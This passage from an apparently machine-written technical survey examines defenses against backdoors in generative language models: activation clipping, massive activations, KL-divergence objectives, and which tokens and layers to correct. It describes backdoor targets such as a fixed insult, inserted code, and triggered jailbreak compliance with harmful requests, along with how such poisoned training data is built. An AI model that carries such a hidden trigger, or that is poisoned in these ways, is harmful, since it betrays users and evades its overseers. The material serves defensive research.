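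Massive activations make the sink easy to recognize. They are so large that RMSNorm shrinks every other coordinate almost to zero. All tokens with massive activations then have nearly the same normalized hidden state, and so nearly the same key, in every text. Training can make the queries of other tokens match this key. An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, found that the value vectors at these tokens are comparatively small, so attending to them changes the output little. Sun and colleagues report that this small contribution is almost identical for every token, and conclude that massive activations work like a constant bias. Clipping them can therefore damage what is in effect part of the model's fixed parameters.

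Transformers can work without such large values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with an extra RMSNorm on the output of each block. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, while attention sinks remained about as common. Perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, where lower is better) fell from 10.1 to 9.8. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), giving small models a separate, protected channel for their answer didn't remove the outlier, which reappeared inside that channel. Either way, a defender who downloads a finished model can't choose how it normalizes its activations.

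### Setting them to zero or to their mean

Sun and colleagues tested how much models depend on these values by changing them only in the layer where they first appear. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy over five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
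|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their own mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero had no effect. The two models evidently depend on the very large activations, but not on the small differences in these activations between texts.

Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, ran similar tests on newer models. Zeroing the massive activations in the output of the feed-forward block raised the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia text from 6.94 to 21,601. Replacing them with a mean was just as bad, but Raman and colleagues used the mean of all activations in the tensor rather than each activation's own mean, so this doesn't contradict the result in the table. GPT-2's perplexity barely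 changed either way, and zeroing raised it only from 14.80 to 14.91.

Zeroing the large values inside the block, one step before its output, raised the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B only to 7.15. Raman and colleagues conclude that removing massive activations at this point is safe. But they also find that this keeps massive activations from appearing in the output, and it is hard to see why that is harmless when removing them from the output badly damages the model. There are also exceptions, such as Llama 3.2 3B, whose perplexity on a collection of web text rose from 10.79 to 14.77.

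Setting the values to a constant can also harm a model, depending on its architecture. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) covers models that combine standard attention with linear attention, which takes less compute. In these models, replacing the large values with the mean of their channel lowered accuracy on commonsense questions and raised perplexity, while deleting four random coordinates made little difference.

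Massive activations may also help a model withstand small changes to its input. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found that the growth of massive activations during pretraining closely tracks the model's accuracy on perturbed token embeddings. For large models this evidence is only correlational, but if massive activations do make a model more robust, a defense that removes them could make it less so.

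### Which current models have them

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, measured activations in 24 versions of open models newer than LLaMA2, which dates from 2023. They used 5,000 texts averaging about 3,900 tokens and report that 20 of the 24 versions meet the criterion for massive activations.

| Model family | Versions that meet the criterion | Largest activation, lowest to highest version |
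|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 2 of 3 | 7,968 to 22,144 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 of 3 | 3,248 to 22,144 |
| Qwen3 | 4 of 4 | 1,512 to 35,328 |
| Qwen3.5 | 1 of 4 | 122 to 956 |
| Gemma 2 | 3 of 3 | 1,656 to 157,696 |
| Gemma 3 | 2 of 2 | 245,760 to 696,320 |
| Ling-mini | 4 of 4 | 7,648 to 10,240 |
| gpt-oss | 1 of 1 | 43,008 |

These values come from one representative layer per model, so the peak across the whole model can be higher (for example, 30,848 for the largest Qwen2.5). The count of 20 may also be slightly too high. The reported peak is only 59 times the reported median for the smallest Gemma 2 and 742 times for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, so these two models don't qualify unless another token in them meets the criterion.

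Model family affects the peak more than the number of parameters does. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters has a peak about seven times that of Qwen3 with 32 billion. In the only two pairs compared, mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward blocks, had peaks 14 and 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar size. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, left the peak almost unchanged in two of three Qwen2.5 models and lowered it by about a quarter in the third, so defenders can expect massive activations in chat models too.

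A model that misses the criterion may still be unsafe to clip. The smallest Qwen2.5 has activations of 7,968 and misses it only because the median at the same token is unusually high, at 13.9. Qwen3.5 looks like the easiest of these families to clip because its values are small in absolute terms, but the survey doesn't test whether the model depends on its largest ones.

### A three-sigma ceiling on such a coordinate

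Suppose a defender records one coordinate at every token of a clean text and sets its ceiling at three standard deviations above the mean, the rule behind the BadActs detector's ranges. The text has 500 tokens. The coordinate is 1,000 at the start token and close to 0 everywhere else. Then

$$\text{mean}=\frac{1{,}000}{500}=2,\qquad \text{SD}=\sqrt{\frac{1{,}000^2}{500}-2^2}\approx 44.7,\qquad \text{ceiling}\approx 2+3\times 44.7\approx 136$$

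At the start token, clipping cuts the value from 1,000 to 136, even though the model needs the large value. At any other token, a trigger could raise the coordinate from 0 to 100, which would be highly abnormal there, and clipping would leave it unchanged because it is below the ceiling of 136.

A larger clean set wouldn't help. If a coordinate takes the value $M$ at a share $p$ of tokens and 0 at the rest, then $M$ lies

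$$\frac{M-pM}{M\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

standard deviations above the mean. For one token in 500 this is 22.3, whatever $M$ is. The three-sigma rule clips every value of this kind that occurs at fewer than 10% of tokens. Outlier features fare much better. If a coordinate is 8 at 6% of tokens, which is the minimum share in the definition, the ceiling is 6.2, and at 10% of tokens the rule leaves the 8 alone.

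The ceiling also grows in proportion to $M$. If one token in 500 reached Gemma 3's peak activation of 696,320, the ceiling would be about 95,000.

Cutting a massive activation to 136 may do less harm than the experiments that set it to zero suggest, because the next layer normalizes the hidden state first. If a start token has 4,096 coordinates, one at 1,000 and the others at 0.2, its large coordinate is 64.0 after RMSNorm without the cut and 63.7 with it, so the token's key would hardly change. Sun, Canziani and colleagues likewise found that once massive activations dominate the normalized hidden state, making them larger adds little to the attention sink. However, the late blocks that normally cancel the large value might still subtract about 1,000, leaving that coordinate near −860. No published experiment seems to measure the net effect.

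A ceiling strict enough to catch triggers would be much more harmful. If ordinary tokens have a standard deviation of 0.5 in this coordinate, a useful ceiling is about 1.5. After normalization, applying that ceiling to the start token would reduce its large coordinate from 64.0 to 7.4 and raise all the others from 0.01 to 1.0, which is close to the effect of setting the massive activation to zero.

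### Leaving out the start token or certain coordinates

The simplest repair is to leave the start token unclipped. The closest test is in Armstrong (2026), *Written Once, Read Differently*, although it involves neither clipping nor backdoors. He studied how a model's answer to one yes/no question influences its answer to the next. He removed this influence by setting every hidden state's component along one direction to a constant value in a band of layers.

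When Armstrong did this at every token, the perplexity of Gemma 2 27B rose to 15.4 times normal. When Armstrong left the start token unchanged, perplexity was only 1.10 times normal, and the influence between answers was still gone. Under the same condition, perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in the other 18 instruction-tuned models. This suggests that much of the damage from changing activations at every token comes from changing them at the start token.

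Leaving out the start token also reduces security only slightly if the model's input always begins with the same marker token. That token can't attend to anything after it, so its hidden state is the same with and without a trigger. This doesn't hold if the input begins with the user's first word, because that word could be the trigger.

In models like Mixtral, the defender would also have to spare delimiters and some short words. These come later in the text and can contain information about an earlier trigger. They are also hard to list in advance, since LLaMA2-7B has massive activations at the first period or line break but not at later ones. Armstrong also tried sparing every token with an unusually large hidden state, but this worked less well. With a threshold of ten times the median hidden-state length, the perplexity of Gemma 2 27B was still 2.61 times normal. An attacker could also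 exploit such a rule by making the trigger produce very large hidden states, which the defense would leave untouched.

A defender could instead exempt a few coordinates from clipping at all tokens. There is a precedent in quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. With 8 bits and a largest value of 1,000, the values that can be stored are about 8 apart, so an ordinary activation of 0.2 is rounded to 0. Dettmers and colleagues therefore keep the outlier coordinates in higher precision and store only the rest in 8 bits.

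Exempting coordinates from clipping has two drawbacks for a backdoor defense that don't matter in quantization. A trigger can change an exempt coordinate by any amount at any token. The defender may also have to exempt more than the massive activations. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that, in six models, a single coordinate in the input of a feed-forward block controls whether massive activations appear. Clipping that coordinate could switch them off even if the defender had exempted every massive activation.

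### Separate bounds, quantiles and learned bounds

Bounds that depend on the position would avoid both problems in the 500-token example. The start token could have a range around 1,000 and all other tokens a range around 0. For the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B, three standard deviations around its usual value would give a range from about 2,130 to 2,980. Quantization researchers already do something similar. They use a separate scale for each token, and PrefixQuant handles the tokens with massive activations as a group. Using separate bounds to defend against backdoors is still conjecture, and it would also require knowing which later tokens need the wide range.

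A stricter version would replace each massive activation with its recorded mean, so a trigger could no longer use those values. The LLaMA2 results show that this can leave performance on ordinary text nearly unchanged. But Sun and colleagues made the replacement in only one layer, and the results from the hybrid models show that it doesn't work everywhere.

Robust quantiles avoid the inflated standard deviation by setting the ceiling at a high percentile of clean activations, such as the 99th. But no percentile works for both ordinary tokens and tokens with massive activations if they share a ceiling. In the 500-token example, the massive activation makes up 0.2% of the values. A ceiling at the 99th percentile would be close to 0, which would catch triggers at ordinary tokens but erase the massive activation. A ceiling at the 99.9th percentile would be 1,000 and would catch nothing. In a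 4,000-token text, even the 99.9th percentile is close to 0, so that ceiling would also erase the massive activation.

Chen, Tian and colleagues tried a cutoff at 99.9% when converting activations of eight models to 8 bits, using one scale for each model's peak layer. For most models with medium or high peaks, the signal-to-error ratio fell from 10–14 decibels to 0.2–0.4, which means the error had more than 90% of the power of the original activations. Massive activations account for most of the power in such a layer, and the cutoff removes almost all of it. The researchers measured neither perplexity nor accuracy in this test, so it doesn't show how much worse the models' text would be.

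Learned bounds, as in MMBM, should protect the massive activations without a list of exceptions, because the bounds are trained to preserve clean outputs and clipping those activations would change them. But if each coordinate has one bound for all tokens, that bound would have to be high enough for the massive activations, and a trigger could still raise the coordinate far above normal at ordinary tokens. OmniQuant, a quantization method, is a partial precedent. It learns where to clip a model's weights, which don't raise this problem because they are the same for every token.

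The most promising combination, apparently still untested, is to leave a fixed start marker unclipped and learn clipping bounds for the remaining tokens from clean text. Armstrong's results support exempting the marker, and the classifier defenses support learning the bounds from clean data.

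## From one target label to open-ended text

To learn clipping bounds from clean text, a defender needs to measure how much the clipping changes the model. Classifier defenses use class scores and accuracy for this, but a model that writes open-ended text has neither. Next-token probabilities can replace class scores fairly directly, but poisoned accuracy is much harder to replace because most prompts have more than one good answer.

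### Where classifier defenses use the list of classes

The margin in MM-BD and MMAC compares one class with all the others, and MMBM's logit-matching term includes every class. Checking MMBM's accuracy requirement also requires a correct label for each clean example, and measuring poisoned accuracy requires one for each triggered example.

Few of these methods need to know which label the attacker chose:

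| Method | Use of classes | Target label |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype-guided training, basic version | An average activation vector for each class | Must infer one |
| Distribution correction | A search for a trigger between each pair of classes | Must infer one or more |
| MMAC | Logits, accuracy and the margin of every class | Treats every class as a possible target |
| MMBM | Logits and accuracy | Not needed |
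| UNIT | Labels and accuracy | Not needed |
| BadActs purifier | Logits | Not needed |
| BadActs detector | None | Not needed |

Most of them therefore need a short list of possible answers, but not a single target. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, state this assumption explicitly for backdoor detectors: the defender knows the attacker's goal or can list the possibilities. One type of detector they tested searches for a string that, when added to clean inputs, makes the model predict a given label. A defender who doesn't know the target has to consider each label in turn, which is easy for the two-class datasets used in the paper.

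Searching every possible target is hard when the output is text. MMAC starts 50 searches for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, or 500 in all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it would need 1.6 million searches to cover a single next token, and there are about $10^{901}$ possible replies of 200 tokens. A defender could search only a few likely targets, but would then have to guess what the attacker wants, which MMAC was designed to avoid.

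### What a trigger produces instead of a label

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark for backdoors in generative language models. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists it among the first of its kind. The benchmark covers eight attacks on six model architectures. One task is ordinary sentiment classification, included only for comparison with older work. In the others, the attacker wants the model to produce a certain kind of text.

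These targets resemble a label to different degrees, and a fixed insult is the closest. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) uses a version of the benchmark's "sentiment steering" task in which the triggered reply is always "You are stupid!", rather than a subtle change of tone. A normal model almost never writes this sentence, so it identifies the backdoor as clearly as a class label would.

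A fixed refusal is also the same for every prompt, but normal models refuse some requests too, so a defense has to remove the backdoor's refusals and keep the ordinary ones. Kim and colleagues estimate one direction in the residual stream by comparing replies with and without a known trigger, then edit the model's weights to remove it. After the edit, the ASR was at most 3% for the insult but up to 15.5% for the refusal. They explain that the backdoor's refusals largely share a direction with the ordinary refusals that their method tries to preserve.

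When a backdoor inserts code, only part of the output is fixed. In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) trained models to add the line `print("pwned")` to Python programs when the trigger is present. The rest of the program depends on the request, and the line can appear in different places.

The backdoor target least like a label is a harmful policy with no fixed wording. In the benchmark's jailbreaking task, the trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The training data contain 400 harmful requests with the trigger, paired with harmful answers, and 400 without it, paired with the model's original safe responses. Compliance is all that the triggered replies have in common, since they share no sentence.

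Some targets follow a rule. In one of the benchmark's attacks on mathematical reasoning, the model multiplies the correct answer by 2.1, so the wrong answer is different for every question. This resembles the attack by Gu and colleagues that turned each digit into the next one up. But in the mathematical attack, the attacker puts the rule into worked examples in the prompt rather than training it into the model, so this attack isn't a backdoor in the sense used here.

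Li and colleagues tested several defenses against both a fixed refusal and jailbreaking on Llama-2-7B-Chat. These are the average attack success rates over five kinds of trigger, in percent:

| Defense | Fixed refusal | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.09 | 84.24 |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 37.99 | 83.82 |
| Storing weights in 4 bits | 81.50 | 83.03 |
| Pruning weights | 27.20 | 85.66 |
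| Changing the sampling temperature | 18.05 | 83.57 |
| CleanGen | 0.09 | 42.22 |

CleanGen uses a second model to replace suspicious tokens. CROW trains the model to keep its hidden states consistent from layer to layer. It shows the same gap between refusal (4.66%) and jailbreaking (85.62%).

The paper gives two different average success rates for jailbreaking without a defense: 96.14% in its comparison of defenses and 84.24% in its main results. The lower figure is probably correct, because the five values behind the higher one are identical to those for sentiment classification in the main results. The paper also mentions defenses that made jailbreaking more successful, which is true only relative to the lower figure. If the lower figure is correct, every defense except CleanGen had almost no effect.

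CleanGen's 42.22% is better than it looks, because the same backdoored models complied with 33.26% of harmful requests even without a trigger. Perfect purification would therefore still leave compliance at about 33%.

Li and colleagues suggest that a fixed refusal is easier to remove because the trigger always leads to the same output, whereas jailbreaking has no stable pattern. They also suspect that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, which would make jailbreaking easier. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

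### Replacing class scores with next-token probabilities

One could simply apply MMBM's objective to the logits of all 32,000 tokens, but this would give an implausible token as much weight as a likely one. It would also penalize adding the same constant to every logit, which doesn't change the probabilities at all. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids both problems by comparing the probabilities themselves:

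$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and a change matters most for tokens that are likely under $p$.

Let $p$ be the original model's next-token distribution and $\bar p$ the distribution after clipping with bounds $Z$. For each clean prompt $x$, let the original model write a reply $y$ of $T$ tokens. A text version of the MMBM objective would then be

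$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\bar p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t};Z)\big)+\lambda\sum_\ell\|z_\ell\|_2$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before token $t$. The last term still pushes the bounds down, or for hidden states would narrow intervals as in BadActs. In place of the 95% accuracy requirement, the procedure could increase $\lambda$ only while the average divergence stays below some limit $\varepsilon$. The clean prompts need no labels, because the model's own replies serve as the reference. This objective seems to be untested for clipping, and it isn't obvious how to choose $\varepsilon$.

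Kim and colleagues write the goal of backdoor removal as two conditions on the distribution of whole replies. Their method changes the weights, but the conditions apply equally to a model with corrected activations. If $\tau(x)$ is the prompt $x$ with the trigger inserted, they are

$$\bar p(\cdot\mid\tau(x))\approx p(\cdot\mid x),\qquad \bar p(\cdot\mid x)\approx p(\cdot\mid x)$$

The corrected model should answer a triggered prompt as the original model answers it without the trigger, and its answers to ordinary prompts should stay the same. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure only the second requirement. As a substitute for the first, the defender keeps the bounds on activations low, as in MMBM, hoping that the backdoor needs unusually large activations.

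### An example with three tokens

Suppose a reply can begin with only three tokens, and "You" starts the insult. The table shows invented probabilities for these tokens and each row's KL divergence from the untriggered distribution in the top row.

| Prompt | "The" | "This" | "You" | KL divergence | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | – |
| Trigger, no correction | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 3.52 | No |
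| Trigger, correction A | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 | No |
| Trigger, correction B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.57 | Yes |

For correction B, the calculation is

$$0.50\ln\frac{0.50}{0.50}+0.45\ln\frac{0.45}{0.10}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.40}=0+0.677-0.104\approx0.57$$

A test that only checks whether the most likely token stays the same would wrongly reject correction A, which only swaps two harmless openings that were already about equally likely, and wrongly accept correction B, which leaves a 40% chance that the reply starts with "You".

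Averaging over a long reply can hide the problem, though. If correction B had a divergence of 0.57 at the first token of a 200-token reply and zero at the others, the average would be only 0.003 per token. That would look excellent next to the average divergences of 0.03 and 0.11 that Kim and colleagues report for their own method on ordinary prompts. A defender who cares about rare but serious changes should also check the largest divergence in each reply.

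### Why poisoned accuracy has no exact counterpart

A stop sign with a yellow square on it is still a stop sign, so a classifier's answer is either right or wrong. A request for travel advice has many good answers. The natural reference is the model's answer to the same request without the trigger, but that answer may differ each time it is sampled. Once two replies differ in one token, each later token follows a different text, so comparing the replies position by position no longer makes sense. Computing probabilities along one fixed reply solves this problem, but it doesn't test what the corrected model would write by itself.

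The untriggered answer can also be a bad reference. It may be wrong or harmful. For example, the backdoored models complied with a third of jailbreaking prompts even without the trigger. The trigger may also change what a good answer should contain. One of the benchmark's triggers is the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of an instruction. A good reply might well mention OpenAI, but the reply to the same instruction without the phrase would not.

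A low attack success rate is even weaker evidence of correct behavior for a text generator than for a classifier, because a generator has far more ways to be wrong. For example, a model with a backdoor that makes it insult the user could stop doing so and write nonsense instead.

### Whether classifier defenses fail on generated text

Min and colleagues claim that existing defenses designed for image and text classification fail for text generation. Their main experiments compare CROW with fine-tuning, pruning and quantization, which all change the weights or how precisely they are stored. An appendix adds CleanGen to the comparison. They didn't test activation clipping, and neither did Li and colleagues or Kim and colleagues. The claim may also hold for clipping, but these experiments aren't evidence that it does.

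Even for the methods they did test, the outcome depends heavily on the details of the experiment. For a backdoor that makes Llama-2-7B-Chat give a fixed refusal, the CROW experiments found an average attack success rate of 63.42% after pruning and 39.52% after quantization, while Li and colleagues report 27.20% and 81.50%. The two papers share authors and list the same success rates before any defense, so they probably used the same backdoored models. The pruning methods differ, but both papers describe the quantization as 4-bit.

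There is also a reason to think that clipping could work against fixed strings, although nobody seems to have tested it. Because token probabilities multiply, a whole reply can't be more probable than its first token:

$$P(\text{“You are stupid!”})\le P(\text{“You”})$$

If clipping reduces the probability that the reply starts with "You" from 0.98 to 0.05, the insult can appear as the full reply at most 5% of the time, whatever happens at later tokens. The opening token then acts much like a classifier's label, because the defense only has to push one logit below a few others at one point in the string.

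This reasoning is weaker for inserted code, because the model can insert the line at many points in the program. If a defense lowers the chance of insertion to 5% at each of 20 places, and the chances are independent, the line still appears in $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%, of programs. For jailbreaking, there may be no decisive token, since harmful replies can begin in many ways, some of which also begin harmless replies.

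The weight edit by Kim and colleagues offers some indirect support for treating fixed strings as a special case. Removing one direction per layer reduced average ASR from 99.50% to 1.67% on Gemma 3 4B and from 99.08% to 5.00% on Qwen3 4B. It reduced ASR to 0% when the backdoor inserted a secret key into code, so a correction that affects every token can work even when the string's position varies. But all their targets contain a fixed string, and they assumed the defender already knows the trigger.

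### Measuring success and cost

If the attacker's target is a fixed string, a program can search the replies for it. Refusals are harder to detect because a model can phrase them in many ways, and a search for one phrase would miss most of them. Judging whether a reply to a harmful request is harmful usually requires a person or another language model.

Kim and colleagues also report how often the attacker's output appears without a trigger, the rate of harmful replies, and scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. They measure KL divergence only on ordinary prompts. For triggered prompts they rely on attack success rate, so they don't test directly whether the model gives the answer it would have given without the trigger.

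These measures can disagree. On Gemma 3, ordinary fine-tuning improved capability scores by 0.77% on average, but the fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the backdoored model was 0.54, about 18 times that of the weight-edited model. Capability tests may miss changes in style or tone, while KL divergence also counts changes that nobody would mind. It even counts improvements, because it measures any difference from the backdoored model, whose ordinary answers the poisoned training may have made worse.

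A defense can damage a model's text without changing the reported perplexity. In the benchmark, the best sampling temperature against the fixed refusal was 3.0. At this temperature, all logits are divided by 3 before softmax, which makes unlikely tokens much more likely. If one token had a probability of 98% and the other 2% were spread evenly over 32,000 tokens, the first token's probability would fall to about 0.4%. Real distributions aren't that even, but unless the program also excludes unlikely tokens, the text would probably be close to unreadable. Yet Li and colleagues report a perplexity of 7.66, exactly the same as without a defense. This figure evidently reflects the unchanged model rather than the text it produces at this temperature.

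Min and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate, from 0 to 10, the helpfulness of replies to a standard set of questions. This evaluates the text itself, but the starting score can be misleading. Llama-2-7B models with the insult backdoor averaged only 2.51, and fine-tuning on 100 clean examples raised the average to 5.27. It is hard to tell how much of the increase comes from removing the backdoor and how much from giving a poor model a little more training.

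### Comparing with a never-poisoned twin

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, propose a way to separate the two. They train a twin of the backdoored model with the same recipe and random seed but without the poison, and apply the same defense to it. If $Q$ is clean accuracy and $\mathcal D$ the defense, the two costs are

$$c_{\text{reported}}=Q(\theta_{\text{poisoned}})-Q(\mathcal D\theta_{\text{poisoned}}),\qquad c_{\text{tare}}=Q(\theta_{\text{twin}})-Q(\mathcal D\theta_{\text{twin}})$$

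The twin's loss is called the tare, after the weight of an empty container. It measures how much the defense harms a model that has no backdoor to remove.

On CIFAR-10 networks with a BadNets trigger, seven of eight defenses lowered the twin's accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined it. One of the seven, SAU, lowered the poisoned network's accuracy by 1.39 points but the twin's by 2.70, so the reported loss can't be due simply to removing a backdoor.

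The same defenses can raise or lower a network's score, depending on how well the network was trained beforehand. In a popular benchmark for image classifiers, the training schedule for three attacks, including WaNet, never lowers the learning rate, which leaves the networks undertrained. Three defenses that retrain the network raised the WaNet twin's score by an average of 1.84 points. After Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule, the same defenses lowered it by 0.78 points.

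None of the eight defenses clips activations, but MMBM and its successors, which do, show the same pattern. They reduce accuracy by about the same amount in networks with and without a backdoor, so most of the loss seems to come from clipping itself.

The evidence for language models is thin. In an exploratory experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, two defenses lowered scores on a knowledge test by an average of 11.5 points. Based on the reported difference between the models, the twin lost about 10. Xu and colleagues base no claim on this experiment and note that nobody would deploy the defenses at the settings tested.

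For generated text, a twin could also provide a better reference than the backdoored model's untriggered answer. Researchers could give the twin the prompt with the trigger and compare its replies with those of the corrected model. If the trigger is "Discussing OpenAI", the twin would respond to the phrase's ordinary meaning without following the attacker's instructions. This comparison would come closer to poisoned accuracy than ASR does, but it still wouldn't give one correct answer per prompt, and a defender who has only the backdoored model couldn't make it.

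## Which token and which layer to change

Purifying a classifier means correcting one prediction per input. A generative language model makes a new prediction for every token, and the trigger can affect each one through data the model stored while processing the prompt, so correcting activations only at the last prompt token may fail. The best-tested alternative, a weight edit called NEEDLE, acts on every token in most layers, but the defender has to know the trigger.

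### A trigger at token 3 of a 20-token prompt

In every layer, attention computes a key and a value for each token from its hidden state, and later tokens use both. Since no token can attend to anything after it, the prompt's keys and values stay the same while the model writes its reply. Programs that run language models therefore usually store them to reuse for each new token.

Suppose a model has 32 layers and receives a 20-token prompt with the trigger at token 3:

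1. Tokens 1 and 2 come before the trigger, so their hidden states contain nothing about it.
2. In layer 1, only token 3's key and value depend on the trigger. Tokens 4 to 20 can attend to token 3 there, so from layer 2 on, their keys and values can depend on it too.
3. After layer 32, the model uses the hidden state at token 20 to choose the first reply token, which becomes token 21.
4. Token 21 attends to the stored keys and values of tokens 1 to 20 in every layer, and so does every token after it.

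If we count one key-value pair per token and layer, the model stores 640 pairs for the prompt, and 559 of them can contain information about the trigger. If the defender corrects the output of layer 15 at token 20, only 17 of those 559 pairs change (token 20 in layers 16 to 32), and the other 542 stay the same. Layers 16 to 32 can even bring the trigger's effect back to token 20 by attending to token 3 again. If the defender corrects token 20 after every layer, the first reply token may be right, but the model can still attend to the trigger at token 3 when it processes token 21.

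Triggers do work from such early positions. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports almost the same attack success rate (ASR) whether the trigger is at the start, middle or end of the prompt. Information about the trigger also reaches the last prompt token in early layers. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to recognize triggered prompts from that token's hidden state. The classifiers were 90% to 100% accurate from layer 1 on, even for a backdoor whose trigger could be anywhere in the prompt.

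### Where to intervene

A defender can choose between four sets of tokens:

| Tokens to correct | What this can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger tokens | Later tokens reading the trigger | The defender must know where the trigger is and correct it in an early layer |
| Last prompt token | A harmful first reply token | Later tokens can still read the trigger |
| Last prompt token and all reply tokens | A harmful choice at any point | The trigger stays in storage, so the correction must work every time |
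| All tokens | Harmful choices and most of the storage | It also changes the start token and every clean token |

The last prompt token determines how the reply begins, so correcting the reply tokens without it would leave the beginning uncorrected. For the insult "You are stupid!", the choice of how to begin could matter most.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* gives the most detailed evidence on which layer to change. Its 8-billion-parameter model continues an English prompt in French if the prompt ends with a specific nine-token Latin phrase. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the information about this phrase at its last token. From layer 28 on, corrupting the last token stopped the switch to French, but corrupting the other eight had little effect. A correction at the trigger tokens would therefore have to be made in an early layer.

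Corrupting the last prompt token in any layer stopped the switch to French, but this is weak evidence for correcting only that token. The token was part of the trigger, so corrupting it in an early layer also destroyed part of the phrase, which wouldn't happen if the trigger came earlier in the prompt. The main measure was the model's preference for French at the next token, which doesn't show whether later reply tokens would have been French. Corrupting the last token also sometimes made the model write nonsense.

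Yu and colleagues provide a better argument for a small intervention. They built a vector from the outputs of the few attention heads that mattered most for a backdoor, and subtracting it from a single hidden state lowered ASR to 0.39% in the best case. One correction can evidently be enough for some backdoors, perhaps because the start of a reply largely determines the rest. A model that has begun to answer normally is unlikely to switch to a fixed refusal halfway through, even if it can still attend to the trigger.

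### One wrong token in a hundred

Distribution correction, the image defense that shifts activations back toward their clean distribution, wrongly flagged up to 20% of clean pictures in the target class. That may be tolerable, since the other 80% keep their original label. A detector that decides separately for each token needs a far lower error rate. If it wrongly alters a share $p$ of clean tokens, and the errors are independent, the chance that a reply of $T$ tokens escapes untouched is

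$$(1-p)^T$$

With $p=1\%$ and $T=300$, this is about 4.9%:

| Tokens wrongly altered | 50-token reply untouched | 300-token reply untouched | 1,000-token reply untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.5% | 4.9% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 74.1% | 36.8% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 90.5% |

To leave 80% of 300-token replies untouched, the detector could alter only about one clean token in 1,345. This assumes the errors are independent, which they probably aren't. If computer code often sets off the detector, for example, the same error rate would leave more replies untouched but alter more tokens in replies that contain code.

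Changing a token's hidden state may not change which token the model chooses next. But it does change the keys and values that later layers store for that token, so it can affect later parts of the reply.

A large correction can do harm even in an irrelevant direction. In one test on Gemma-3-4B, Kim and colleagues used harmful requests that the model had previously refused, and changed the hidden states in a middle layer at the last prompt token and every reply token. The unchanged model refused 95.3% of the requests. Changes in random directions, as large as those needed to remove the model's refusal directions, lowered this to between 56.3% and 81.3%.

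A defender could avoid the accumulation by checking the prompt once and correcting the whole reply if the prompt looks suspicious. The false-alarm rate would then apply once per input, as in BadActs. In a long conversation, however, the defender would have to repeat the check whenever new text arrives. The other option is to correct every token without a detector, using a correction that barely changes ordinary hidden states.

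### From bounds on each coordinate to one direction

Removing a single direction can be such a correction. If $b$ is a vector of length 1 and $h$ is a hidden state, the projection formula is

$$h'=h-b\,(b^\top h)$$

The number $b^\top h$ measures how far $h$ extends along $b$. The subtraction makes this number zero and leaves the component of $h$ perpendicular to $b$ unchanged.

A two-dimensional example shows why this can work where clipping doesn't. Take the two coordinates from the comparison of DAN and BadActs, which have a correlation of 0.9 and three-sigma ranges of −3 to 3. Along the direction $b=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, their standard deviation on clean text is only about 0.32. The trigger adds 1.5 to the first coordinate and subtracts 1.5 from the second:

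| | Hidden state | Both coordinates in range | Component along $b$ | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | (1.0, 0.8) | Yes | 0.14 | (0.9, 0.9) |
| Trigger | (2.5, −0.7) | Yes | 2.26 | (0.9, 0.9) |

Clipping at three standard deviations changes neither hidden state, although the triggered one is about seven standard deviations from the mean along $b$. Projection makes the triggered and clean hidden states identical. It also changes the clean one slightly, which would matter if the model used the difference between the coordinates for something else.

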